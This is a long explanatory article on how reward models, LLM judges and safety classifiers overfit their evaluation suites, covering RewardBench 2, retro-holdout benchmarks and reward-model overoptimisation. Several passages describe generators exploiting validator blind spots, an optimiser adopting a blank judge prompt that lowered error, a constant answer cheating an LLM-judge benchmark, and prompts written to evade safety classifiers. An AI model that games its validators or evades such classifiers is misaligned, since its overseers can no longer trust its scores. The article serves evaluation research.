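4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

In step 2 the developer learns only that the training score was about right. The algorithm reveals something about the hidden cases only when the validator has overfitted the training set, and even then it adds noise to the answer. It does this using differential privacy, a mathematical technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one person's record. Here the noise stops the developer from learning much about any one hidden case.

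Under the bound, every answer is, with high probability, close to the truth until the budget runs out. The permitted number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden cases. The number of times the developer may be caught overfitting can grow almost as fast as the square of the number of hidden cases.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data in which the attributes had no relation to the label. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip, and split them equally into a training set and a hidden set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier that took a vote of the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the hidden set, although its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random. So even 10,000 held-out cases don't prevent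 overfitting when the analyst has consulted them about thousands of attributes. When the analyst used the hidden set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found it when using Thresholdout.

Both experiments used less noise than the proof requires. Taken literally, the theorem would need about five million hidden cases to answer 50 questions to within 5 points, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

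Thresholdout is also harder to use with validators because it works best when the training cases and the hidden cases come from the same source. A reward model's training pairs seldom closely resemble the suite's items, so its scores on the two sets would often differ for reasons unrelated to overfitting, and each such difference would use up budget. The Ladder has no such requirement. But both algorithms require the owner to keep the verdicts hidden, and the items of RewardBench and JudgeBench are public, so a developer can run them privately any number of times without anyone keeping count.

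### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

The best-known benchmarks in machine learning were still useful after a few years, although theory alone implies they should have become worthless. The evidence for this is extensive, but it comes from ordinary benchmarks, which don't test validators.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had by then used for almost ten years. They collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and 10,000 for ImageNet, which is far larger and more varied. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same sources and giving the people who checked the labels the same instructions.

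Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and newer models lost less than older ones. The best model in the comparison beat AlexNet, an early neural network, by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images (82.9% against 56.5%) and by 28.2 points on the new ones (72.2% against 44.0%). If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, part of that gain should have vanished on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely explanation. This comparison could reveal only overfitting that grew as the old images were reused, not an inflation equal for all models.

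*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem of harder images by comparing scores on two parts of the same test set. It covers 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle splits each competition's test cases, usually at random, into a public part and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. If participants had overfitted the public part, their public scores should have been higher than their private ones.

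In the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely apart from a few outliers. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the differences were typically below one point. One speech-recognition contest received 24,263 submissions on 3,171 public cases. If the submissions had been independent and each had a true accuracy of 75%, the top tenth's public scores would have exceeded that by more than a point on average. In fact, the top tenth scored slightly higher on the private cases. Roelofs and colleagues did find more large gaps than chance should produce, especially among top submissions, but with such large test sets even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

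Overfitting did occur in individual cases. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data with close to 2,000 participants. The team leading the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, ranks them by private scores because public ones were sometimes overfitted. Still, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a look back at 15 years of the site, also reports that public and private scores are generally correlated.

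### Are validators as safe?

One reason for the good results is that the test sets were large. Among the accuracy competitions for which Roelofs and colleagues list the number of public cases, the median is about 3,000. Six had fewer than 500, and at least three of these six (with 90, 209 and 400 public cases) were among the outliers. Small sets also give noisier scores, so this doesn't prove that participants overfitted them, but the reassuring average is still weak evidence about suites with 154 items. A suite with thousands of items often has the same weakness, because developers also compare versions on smaller parts of it.

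Developers' habits may also limit overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who look at a held-out set only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder by hand. That is plausible for image classifiers in a decade when accuracy rose by 26 points, but less plausible for a reward model whose developers are trying to gain the last half-point on a leaderboard, or for a program that tries hundreds of prompts overnight and keeps the one with the highest score.

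Of these reasons, the similarity of competing models is the most likely to apply to validator suites. Many reward models start from the same few base models and train on overlapping public data, so their errors should be strongly correlated. This would keep the inflation well below the figures in the table above that assume independence, though probably not near zero on the smallest suites. The ImageNet and Kaggle results give good reason to doubt that repeated selection has ruined the larger validator suites, but the arithmetic is a better guide for the small ones. An owner could measure the inflation directly by releasing the verdicts for a random half of the items and comparing scores on the two halves a year later.

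Kaggle also prevents participants from choosing which private scores become public, a safeguard many leaderboards lack. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined the lack of this safeguard on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots (generators, not validators) by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous replies. The paper found that a handful of large companies had privately tested many variants of their models on the site and could choose which result to make public. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. The best of 27 equally good variants would, on average, score two standard errors above its true level.

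The site's operators replied that they publish scores only for models that the developer goes on to release, and that variants differ, so a developer who picks the one visitors prefer may be picking a better model. This is a fair point, as in the example of the 50 unequal validators, where half the lead was real. It justifies using votes to choose a variant, but not using the same votes to score it. Votes cast after the choice would avoid the problem. A developer who runs a public validator suite in private can choose among versions in the same way, and leaves no record of how many were rejected.

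### Tuning a judge's prompt on fifteen cases

Overfitting from repeated selection is probably worst when developers adapt a language-model judge to their own task. They often collect only a few dozen cases with human verdicts, rewrite the judge's prompt until its verdicts match the human ones, and report the final agreement on the same cases. A new prompt takes minutes to write, so they may try many versions.

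Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports results from commercial practice. One of his judges rated the code in software directories from 1 to 5. Tuned on 15 directories, it matched the reference rating exactly on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched 51.9%. If the 15 were among the 54 and their results hadn't changed, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

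Selection alone could produce much of this gap. Among 20 independent prompts that each match 52% of the time, the best should match 11 or 12 of 15. But prompts for one judge are far from independent, and the source of Wahi's labels changed along with the cases. Senior engineers rated 15 of the directories, and another model supplied the reference ratings for the other 39. Wahi had tuned that model until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Some of the lost agreement may be that model's error.

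Wahi then tried to improve the judge over six rounds, each measured on all 54 directories. His percentages correspond to these counts.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting version | 25 (46.3%) |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the ratings | 24 (44.4%) |
| 3 | Maximum ratings for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) |
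| 5 | Maximum ratings for a second type of leak | 23 (42.6%) |
| 6 | Explanation before the rating instead of after | 28 (51.9%) |

He concludes that rewriting the criteria achieved nothing and that changing the order of the output worked. The second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the gain of 9.3 points, or five directories, is measured from the worst round. The gain over the starting version is three directories. Asking for reasons before a verdict is sensible and has earlier support, but a best-of-six result on 54 cases adds little to that support.

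Holding back cases for a final check is the right precaution, but it helps little when there are so few. Wahi's best example comes from tuning an agent's prompt, not a judge's. He split 100 contract cases into 81 for tuning and 19 held out, and the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the first group and 10.5 on the second. He regards this as real evidence that the improvement generalises, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases. His other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and he says they could reveal little short of gross failure. A developer needs about 250 cases not used in tuning to measure an agreement of about 80% to within 5 points either way.

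An automatic optimiser can also select for faults in the measurement. In an early version of Wahi's system, a language model rewrote the judge's prompt and kept whichever version came closest to the human ratings. One rewrite replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the scoring program filled in a 3 every time. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the rewrite. Fresh cases would not have exposed the fault, because a constant 3 would do about as well on them. Wahi's team found it only when a person read the winning prompt.

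## What a lower score on a new suite shows

Suppose a validator scores 93% on a suite that has been public for a year and 73% on a new one. The drop may come from overfitting to the old suite, through leaked items, learned regularities or repeated selection. It can also have other causes, and these may account for more of the drop than overfitting does.

### Four parts of a drop

- **Overfitting.** Some of the old score came from familiarity with the old items or luck with them, and doesn't carry over.
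- **Harder items.** The new items call for finer distinctions, or the scoring rule is stricter. A validator would lose these points even if it had never met the old suite.
- **A different mix of cases.** A validator that is right on 95% of safety items and 65% of mathematics items scores 89% on a suite with four safety items for every mathematics item. If only 40% of the items concern safety, it scores 77%.
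- **Errors in the new verdicts.** If 5% of the verdicts in a suite of pairs are the wrong way round, a validator that is right 90% of the time scores 86%.

Only the first part means the old score was inflated. One validator's two scores aren't enough to separate the four parts, but comparing many validators helps. Harder items should lower every validator's score, while overfitting should mostly lower the scores of validators whose developers had a chance to overfit. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" uses similar reasoning to attribute the lower scores on a rebuilt test set to harder images.

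### How RewardBench 2 differs from RewardBench

Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., ICLR 2026) than on RewardBench. The new suite differs from the old one in almost every respect, so all four parts of the drop could be present.

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased requests that people typed to a chatbot, collected with their consent by the WildChat project. The original RewardBench took its prompts from existing test sets. Malik and colleagues began with about 3,000 prompts, discarded more than a third, and found no overlap with twenty widely used benchmarks. Most of the responses came from a pool of 20 language models, which were sometimes instructed to make subtle mistakes.

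| Domain | Items | What the validator must do | How the researchers settled the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spot false statements | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Notice whether a response obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program tested the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Find the correct solution | Majority vote among models' answers, then a check of every item by hand |
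| Safety | 450 | Judge whether a chatbot should comply or refuse | GPT-4o applied a rubric, then people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | Prefer a response that addresses the request | People checked the method of construction, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | Rank every correct answer above every incorrect one | People checked the items |

Each Ties item has several right answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. A reward model gets extra credit if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is wider than the spread of its scores for the right ones.

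The mathematics, safety and focus domains of RewardBench 2 have counterparts in RewardBench, while its other three domains are new. Each instruction-following item counts about three times as much as a focus item, because the final score is the plain average of the six domain scores and instruction following has about a third as many items. Most models also do worst on instruction following. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scored 95.1% on RewardBench and 76.5% on RewardBench 2, where it passed 96.4% of the safety items but only 41.9% of the instruction-following ones. It averaged 85.5% on the three domains with counterparts, so the new domains account for 9 of the 18.6 points it lost.

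Wrong verdicts probably matter little in at least two domains. The highest-ranked reward model passed 98.4% of the focus items and 96.7% of the safety items, so few of those verdicts can be wrong unless the model learned the same mistakes. The factuality verdicts are less certain. No model in the published list of top scorers exceeds 87.2% in that domain. Malik and colleagues discarded about 30% of the candidate factuality items because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed, but two language models can agree on a wrong verdict.

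### One right answer against three wrong ones

Outside the Ties domain, the right response has to beat three wrong ones instead of one. If $p$ is the probability of winning a single comparison, and the three comparisons are independent, the probability of winning all three is

$$p^3 = 0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

A model with 95% accuracy on pairs would therefore score about 86% in the new format, even if each comparison were as easy as before. A model with 90% would score 73%.

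The three comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same right response. If the model underrates that response, it may well rank several wrong ones above it. For example, a model that assigned scores at random would pass 25% of the items, not the 12.5% the formula gives. A model with 95% accuracy on pairs could score anywhere from 85%, if it never made two errors on the same item, to 95%, if its errors always came in threes. If the scores of right and wrong responses follow bell curves of equal width, the result is 88%. The format alone therefore lowers such a model's score by roughly 7 to 9 points.

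Cubing INF-ORM's old score of 95.1% gives 86.0%, close to the 85.5% it averaged on the three domains with counterparts. For two other leading reward models, the same calculation gives 83.9% and 85.7%, while their actual averages were 85.3% and 82.7%. The agreement is partly luck, since the domain scores behind these averages run from 65% to 97% and the old suite also covers programming and easy chat. But a new format and three new domains are clearly enough to produce a drop this large without any overfitting.

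### Were the outside models fitted to the old suite?

Malik and colleagues have better evidence than the drop itself. They trained 120 reward models without tuning them to either suite and compared them with models from other developers. The old and new scores agreed less for the other developers' models, which they read as a sign of potential "metric capture" by the first version. They don't elaborate, but presumably they mean that other developers had shaped their models to RewardBench. The resulting gain in score would vary between models and would not carry over to a new suite, so the two scores would agree less.

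Across 17 of the researchers' own models, the correlation between scores on the two suites is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But the researchers deliberately made three of these models bad by training them on reversed preferences, and the worst scored 21.9% on the old suite and 6.1% on the new one. Extreme scores like these raise the correlation. Without the three models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.90.

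Liu and colleagues list scores on both suites for eight open reward models from before their second generation. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.84, not much lower. The eight models' scores on the old suite span only 89.0% to 95.1%, while those of the 14 ordinary models from Malik and colleagues span 76.2% to 89.3%. A narrower range weakens a correlation because the same scatter hides more of the trend. If the eight had followed the same trend as the 14, with the same scatter, their correlation would have been about 0.72. Eight models are too few to settle the matter, but their correlation does not support metric capture.

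The level of the scores is more informative. The table pairs outside models with ones Malik and colleagues trained that scored about the same on the new suite.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B (outside) | 90.2 | 56.3 |
| Researchers' own, on Tulu 8B | 76.2 | 55.5 |
| Skywork 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, cleaned data (outside) | 93.1 | 71.8 |
| Researchers' own, on Llama 3.1 8B | 88.6 | 72.1 |
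| LDL-Reward, Gemma 2 27B (outside) | 95.0 | 72.5 |
| Researchers' own, on Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9 | 72.6 |

In each pair, the outside model did much better on the old suite. A straight line through the 14 models shows the same pattern for all eight outside models, which score on average 5.4 points higher on RewardBench than their RewardBench 2 results would predict. The excess is 3.0 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are general chat models whose developers had little reason to tune them to RewardBench.

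Metric capture should produce an excess of this kind, and other researchers have seen similar signs. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench did not reliably bring better results on newer suites. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that the top models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results of training with those models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), written by developers who train reward models, warns that overoptimising for one such suite may lower results on others.

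Part of the excess has at least two innocent explanations. One is that developers improved the skills that RewardBench tests and neglected others. Malik and colleagues' own training runs show how this can happen. They trained two reward models from the same base model, one on Skywork's 2024 data and the other on that data plus the Tulu preference data, about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had judged. Adding the Tulu data lowered the score on RewardBench from 87.1% to 85.9% and raised the score on RewardBench 2 from 65.8% to 68.0%. Repeat runs with the same listed settings differed by at most 0.3 points on RewardBench and 1.1 on RewardBench 2. Skywork's data mainly helped with focus and safety, while the Tulu data helped with factuality, which has no domain of its own in RewardBench. A developer who picked training data by its effect on RewardBench would have left the Tulu data out. But Skywork's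 data also overlaps with RewardBench's prompts, so the comparison doesn't rule out leakage.

The other explanation is that the old verdicts were faulty. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 had decided the verdicts for some of RewardBench's difficult chat items, which favours reward models trained on preferences that GPT-4 generated. Lambert and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in the section built from older preference collections, where some strong models had trained on the training portions of those collections.

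Eight models also don't amount to eight independent observations. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. If that data happened to suit the old suite, it would raise most of the leaderboard's scores at once.

Even if metric capture explains the whole excess, it accounts for only about 5 of the 20 points. The 14 ordinary models that Malik and colleagues trained lost 19.2 points on average, and the seven trained without Skywork data lost 20.5. GPT-4o lost 21.8. Most of the drop therefore comes from the new suite being harder and having a different mix of cases, so a headline that leading reward models "lost 20 points on unseen prompts" would be badly misleading.

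### Writing a twin of an old suite

RewardBench 2 was not meant to be a copy of RewardBench, so a lower score on it does not measure overfitting alone. To do that, a researcher needs new items that differ from the old ones only in having been kept from developers. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) describes how to produce such items for a benchmark that is already public. It calls the result a retro-holdout, meaning a held-out set written after the benchmark's release.

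The writer picks an item at random from the public set, writes a new one based on it, and repeats this without picking the same item twice. The writer doesn't use language models, because they could bias the results. The new set then has to pass four tests.

1. **Difficulty.** Models whose training ended before the public set appeared answer both sets. They can't have seen either, so their scores should agree.
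2. **Machine detection.** A small language model trains on part of both sets and then tries to tell the remaining items apart. It should be right about half the time.
3. **Similarity of meaning.** Software converts each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates how similar the items within each set are, on average. It then mixes the two sets, splits them at random 10,000 times, and repeats the calculation. As Haimes and colleagues explain in a shorter version of the paper, each real set must fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the random splits.
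4. **Human detection.** People see two old items and one new one, and try to pick out the new one. They should succeed about a third of the time.

If the new set fails any of the four tests, the writers revise it and try again. Once it passes all four, they run current models on both sets and treat the difference in scores as inflation. The difficulty test matters most, because without it a lower score on the new set might mean only that the new questions are harder.

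Haimes and colleagues applied the method to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common false answers. TruthfulQA tests generators, and the models studied were ordinary language models from 2023 and early 2024. On the difficulty test, three older models' scores on the public and new sets differed by 1.2, 1.3 and 3.3 points. The detection model was right 53.7% of the time, and people picked out the new item 31.3% of the time. Twenty newer models then answered both sets, and some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

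The twin covers only the non-adversarial items in TruthfulQA's "Misconceptions" category. TruthfulQA filtered its adversarial items by discarding questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the filtering. Any suite whose owner selects items by how a particular model responds to them will have the same problem once that model is no longer available.

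Passing the four tests also doesn't prove that the sets are equivalent. The margin of error on the difficulty test was 2.8 points for one of the older models but 7.4 and 8.0 for the other two, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in difficulty. The older models were much weaker than those under suspicion, and Haimes and colleagues had to give them example questions and several attempts to get useful scores. On similarity of meaning, the sets were at the 6.7th and 93.5th percentiles, only just inside the limits. Revising the set until it passes is also a kind of repeated selection. These weaknesses could account for a difference of a few points, but hardly for one of 16.

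Haimes and colleagues conclude that "evaluation gaming" occurred, but they use the term for any process that separates scores from practical performance. The gap they found doesn't show that anyone cheated, and it doesn't closely track memorisation either. In an earlier experiment that they cite, researchers hid one wrong answer option in each TruthfulQA question and asked models to supply it. Mistral 7B reproduced the exact text most often (15%, against 12% for GPT-4 and 10% for GPT-3.5), yet it had the smallest inflation of the three.

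A twin of RewardBench would be harder to write. Each new item needs a prompt, two responses and a verdict, and the responses should come from the same generators as the old ones, some of which may no longer be available. The difficulty test needs reward models that could not have learned the old items. These reward models, and the language models they were built on, would have to predate both RewardBench and the test sets from which it took its prompts. An owner can avoid these problems by keeping a random part of the original items secret from the start.

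### A safety classifier's fall

Young (2025) found a much larger gap in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, a safety classifier from Alibaba, fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. Young suggests that the classifier may have overfitted the public prompts or trained on them, but the new prompts were not matched to the public ones, so other differences between the two sets may also have contributed.

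First, the new suite had a smaller share of harmless prompts. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless (38%), compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). That change greatly lowers the accuracy of a classifier that lets most prompts through. Llama Guard 3 8B was right about 97.3% of the harmless prompts and 21.8% of the harmful ones, and its accuracy fell from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones. Those figures imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and at least 19% of the harmful new ones, so nearly all of its 26-point fall comes from the change in mix.

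The same calculation doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's lower score. It correctly classified about 90% of both the harmful and the harmless public prompts, but caught at most 36% of the new harmful ones. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, since the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). The margin of error on 145 prompts is 8.2 points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

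The experiment can't separate the two remaining explanations, harder items and overfitting. Young wrote the new prompts in styles he expected to defeat the classifiers, and he acknowledges that this may introduce bias. All nine classifiers in the comparison scored lower on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 points. The two with the highest public scores fell furthest, which fits overfitting, but higher scores can also drop by more points. Young also acknowledges that the gap could reflect a change in the kind of prompt rather than memorisation.

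A score of 33.8% is a serious warning to a company choosing a classifier, whatever the cause, because people trying to get past the classifier will also write prompts they expect to work. To show that the public score was inflated, Young would have needed new prompts as difficult as the public ones, and a few classifiers too old to have been trained on either set.

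## Generators that exploit what the suite does not test

Young wrote his prompts to get past safety classifiers, but a validator can face outputs that are just as hard to judge when nobody is trying to defeat it. Developers use validators to pick the best of a generator's outputs or to train the generator. Both uses favour whatever the validator accepts, including the errors it misses. A suite built from ordinary outputs contains few of those errors, so a validator can score well without anyone gaming the suite and still fail in use.

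### How accepted errors multiply

Suppose a generator attempts 1,000 hard problems and gets 100 right. The validator accepts 90% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones, the same rate of wrong acceptances as on its reference suite. It therefore accepts 90 correct outputs and 18 wrong ones, so 83% of the outputs it accepts are correct.

Now suppose the generator's errors shift to a kind that the validator accepts half the time. The validator still accepts 90 correct outputs, but it now accepts 450 wrong ones, so only 17% of accepted outputs are correct. The generator is no weaker, since it still gets 100 problems right. The validator's specificity has fallen from 98% to 50%, and no one could have predicted this from its suite score.

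Training can produce such a shift in a few rounds. Suppose one wrong output in 100 has a flaw that the validator accepts half the time, such as a missing step in a confident proof, and the validator accepts about 1.5% of the other wrong outputs. It then accepts 2% of wrong outputs overall, as before. The developer trains the generator on the accepted outputs, and the generator's next wrong outputs have the same mix of flaws as the wrong ones the validator accepted. The problems are too hard for the generator to get more than 100 right.

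| | Wrong outputs with the flaw | Outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 108 | 83% |
| After one round | 25% | 213 | 42% |
| After two rounds | 92% | 504 | 18% |

A developer who sees only the validator's verdicts would think the generator had improved almost fivefold. A suite with 500 wrong outputs from before the training would contain about five with the flaw, and if the validator misjudged two or three of them, its score would barely change.

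The example is pessimistic in assuming that the generator cannot learn to solve the problems. If it could, training would favour correct outputs, because the validator accepts them more often than flawed ones. The danger is greatest when producing the flaw is easier to learn than solving the problems.

Outputs can score highly with a validator even when they are nothing like the items in a suite. Zheng, Pang and colleagues reported in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) that a program giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt reached a win rate of 86.5% on a benchmark scored by a language-model judge. The result shows how badly a judge can misjudge an output that no collection of genuine replies would include. They designed the answer to exploit the judge, though, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one like it.

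### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of a generator's output changes as the generator is optimized harder to score well with a validator. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which are long out of date, but later researchers still copy the experiment's design. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used the verdicts of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the "gold" model, instead.

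1. A generator wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these verdicts. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a generator against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy corresponds to the validator, and the gold score to true quality. Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the generator so that its responses get higher proxy scores.

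They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimised generator's outputs have moved from the original ones, in units called nats. For best-of-N selection it has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Picking the best of 16 responses gives 1.8 nats, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the average gain in gold score:

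$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the loss that builds up later. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score itself, which appears to be a slip.)

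With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 responses. The gain is 0.90 standard deviations for the best of 16, 1.00 at the peak, 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. A developer who compared 60,000 responses would gain less than one who compared 16, although the proxy score would be higher.

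The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which are also invented values, the peak is at $d = 2.7$, or 7.4 nats of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to N = 60,000, which is a stricter test than most fitted curves pass.

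### Why quality falls

Noise in the proxy's scores can't explain the fall in the gold score. If each proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold scores and the noise both followed bell curves, the average gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. If the gold scores and the noise had equal variances, the average gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score, as in the example of the 50 unequal validators.

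Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimised outputs that are unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If the proxy had learned to score longer outputs higher, for example, an optimised generator would keep adding words after they stopped improving the output. Ordinary suite items can reveal noise in a validator's scores, but little about how it scores outputs like these.

One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's top score was 0.90, for an answer about a tornado that the gold model scored at −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy scored an answer about a pothole highest. The gold model gave that answer 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, so it can misjudge riddles too. Gao and colleagues note that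 single prompts don't follow the smooth curves, which describe averages over many prompts.

Larger proxies and more training data both made the gold score more robust. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies did little better than chance. Generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy sooner. Penalizing the generator for moving away from its original version, a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings.

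Gao and colleagues found what they call weak evidence that proxies that did equally well on held-out comparisons also held up about equally well under optimisation. This is reassuring for suite owners, but the paper also warns that its curves may not apply to generators that can deliberately manipulate their validators, which the generators it tested could not do.

### What later work added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

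Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-N selection reached with N up to 8,192. This peak gain rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

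They also prove an upper limit on the gain, assuming that the true quality of responses follows a bell curve:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the divergence in nats, and $p$ is the chance that a response is a candidate answer to the prompt. Because the formula takes a minimum, either too little optimisation or too little data can limit the gain. If $pM$ is 1,000, the limit on the gain stops rising at 7.6 nats, or about 5,400 candidates, where it is 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises it to only 4.5 standard deviations.

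The experiments are stronger evidence for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the verdicts, $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ was more clearly the better fit. They trained no generators and used no human preferences, so their results support the general picture from 2022 but don't show where a current generator would start to get worse.

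### Suite scores and best-of-16 selection

A developer choosing a reward model wants to know whether a higher suite score will lead to a better generator. Malik and colleagues tested this for RewardBench 2 with 113 reward models. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a generator, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instruction following. For each reward model, they took the responses it rated highest and scored them on the benchmarks. The average score of these responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score.

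That is strong evidence that the suite measures something useful, but it applies to mild optimisation. Choosing the best of 16 responses moves the output distribution only 1.8 nats from that of the original generator. The researchers also deliberately used a fairly weak generator. With the stronger ones they tried, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the reward model's choice between them revealed little about its quality.

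### Seventeen reinforcement-learning runs

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their own reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the generator averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table shows six of the 17 runs.

| Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, highest-scoring | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
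| Tulu, middling | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, weakest of the decent models | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, reversed preferences | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu, reversed preferences, worst | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

*The last two columns average different sets of benchmarks, so they can't be compared with each other.*

Suite scores identified the bad reward models but did not predict which of the decent ones would train better generators. Nine Tulu-based reward models scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, but the generators trained with them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. In the published figures for these nine, suite score has a correlation of 0.71 with best-of-16 result and −0.26 with reinforcement-learning result. With so few models, the −0.26 is indistinguishable from zero.

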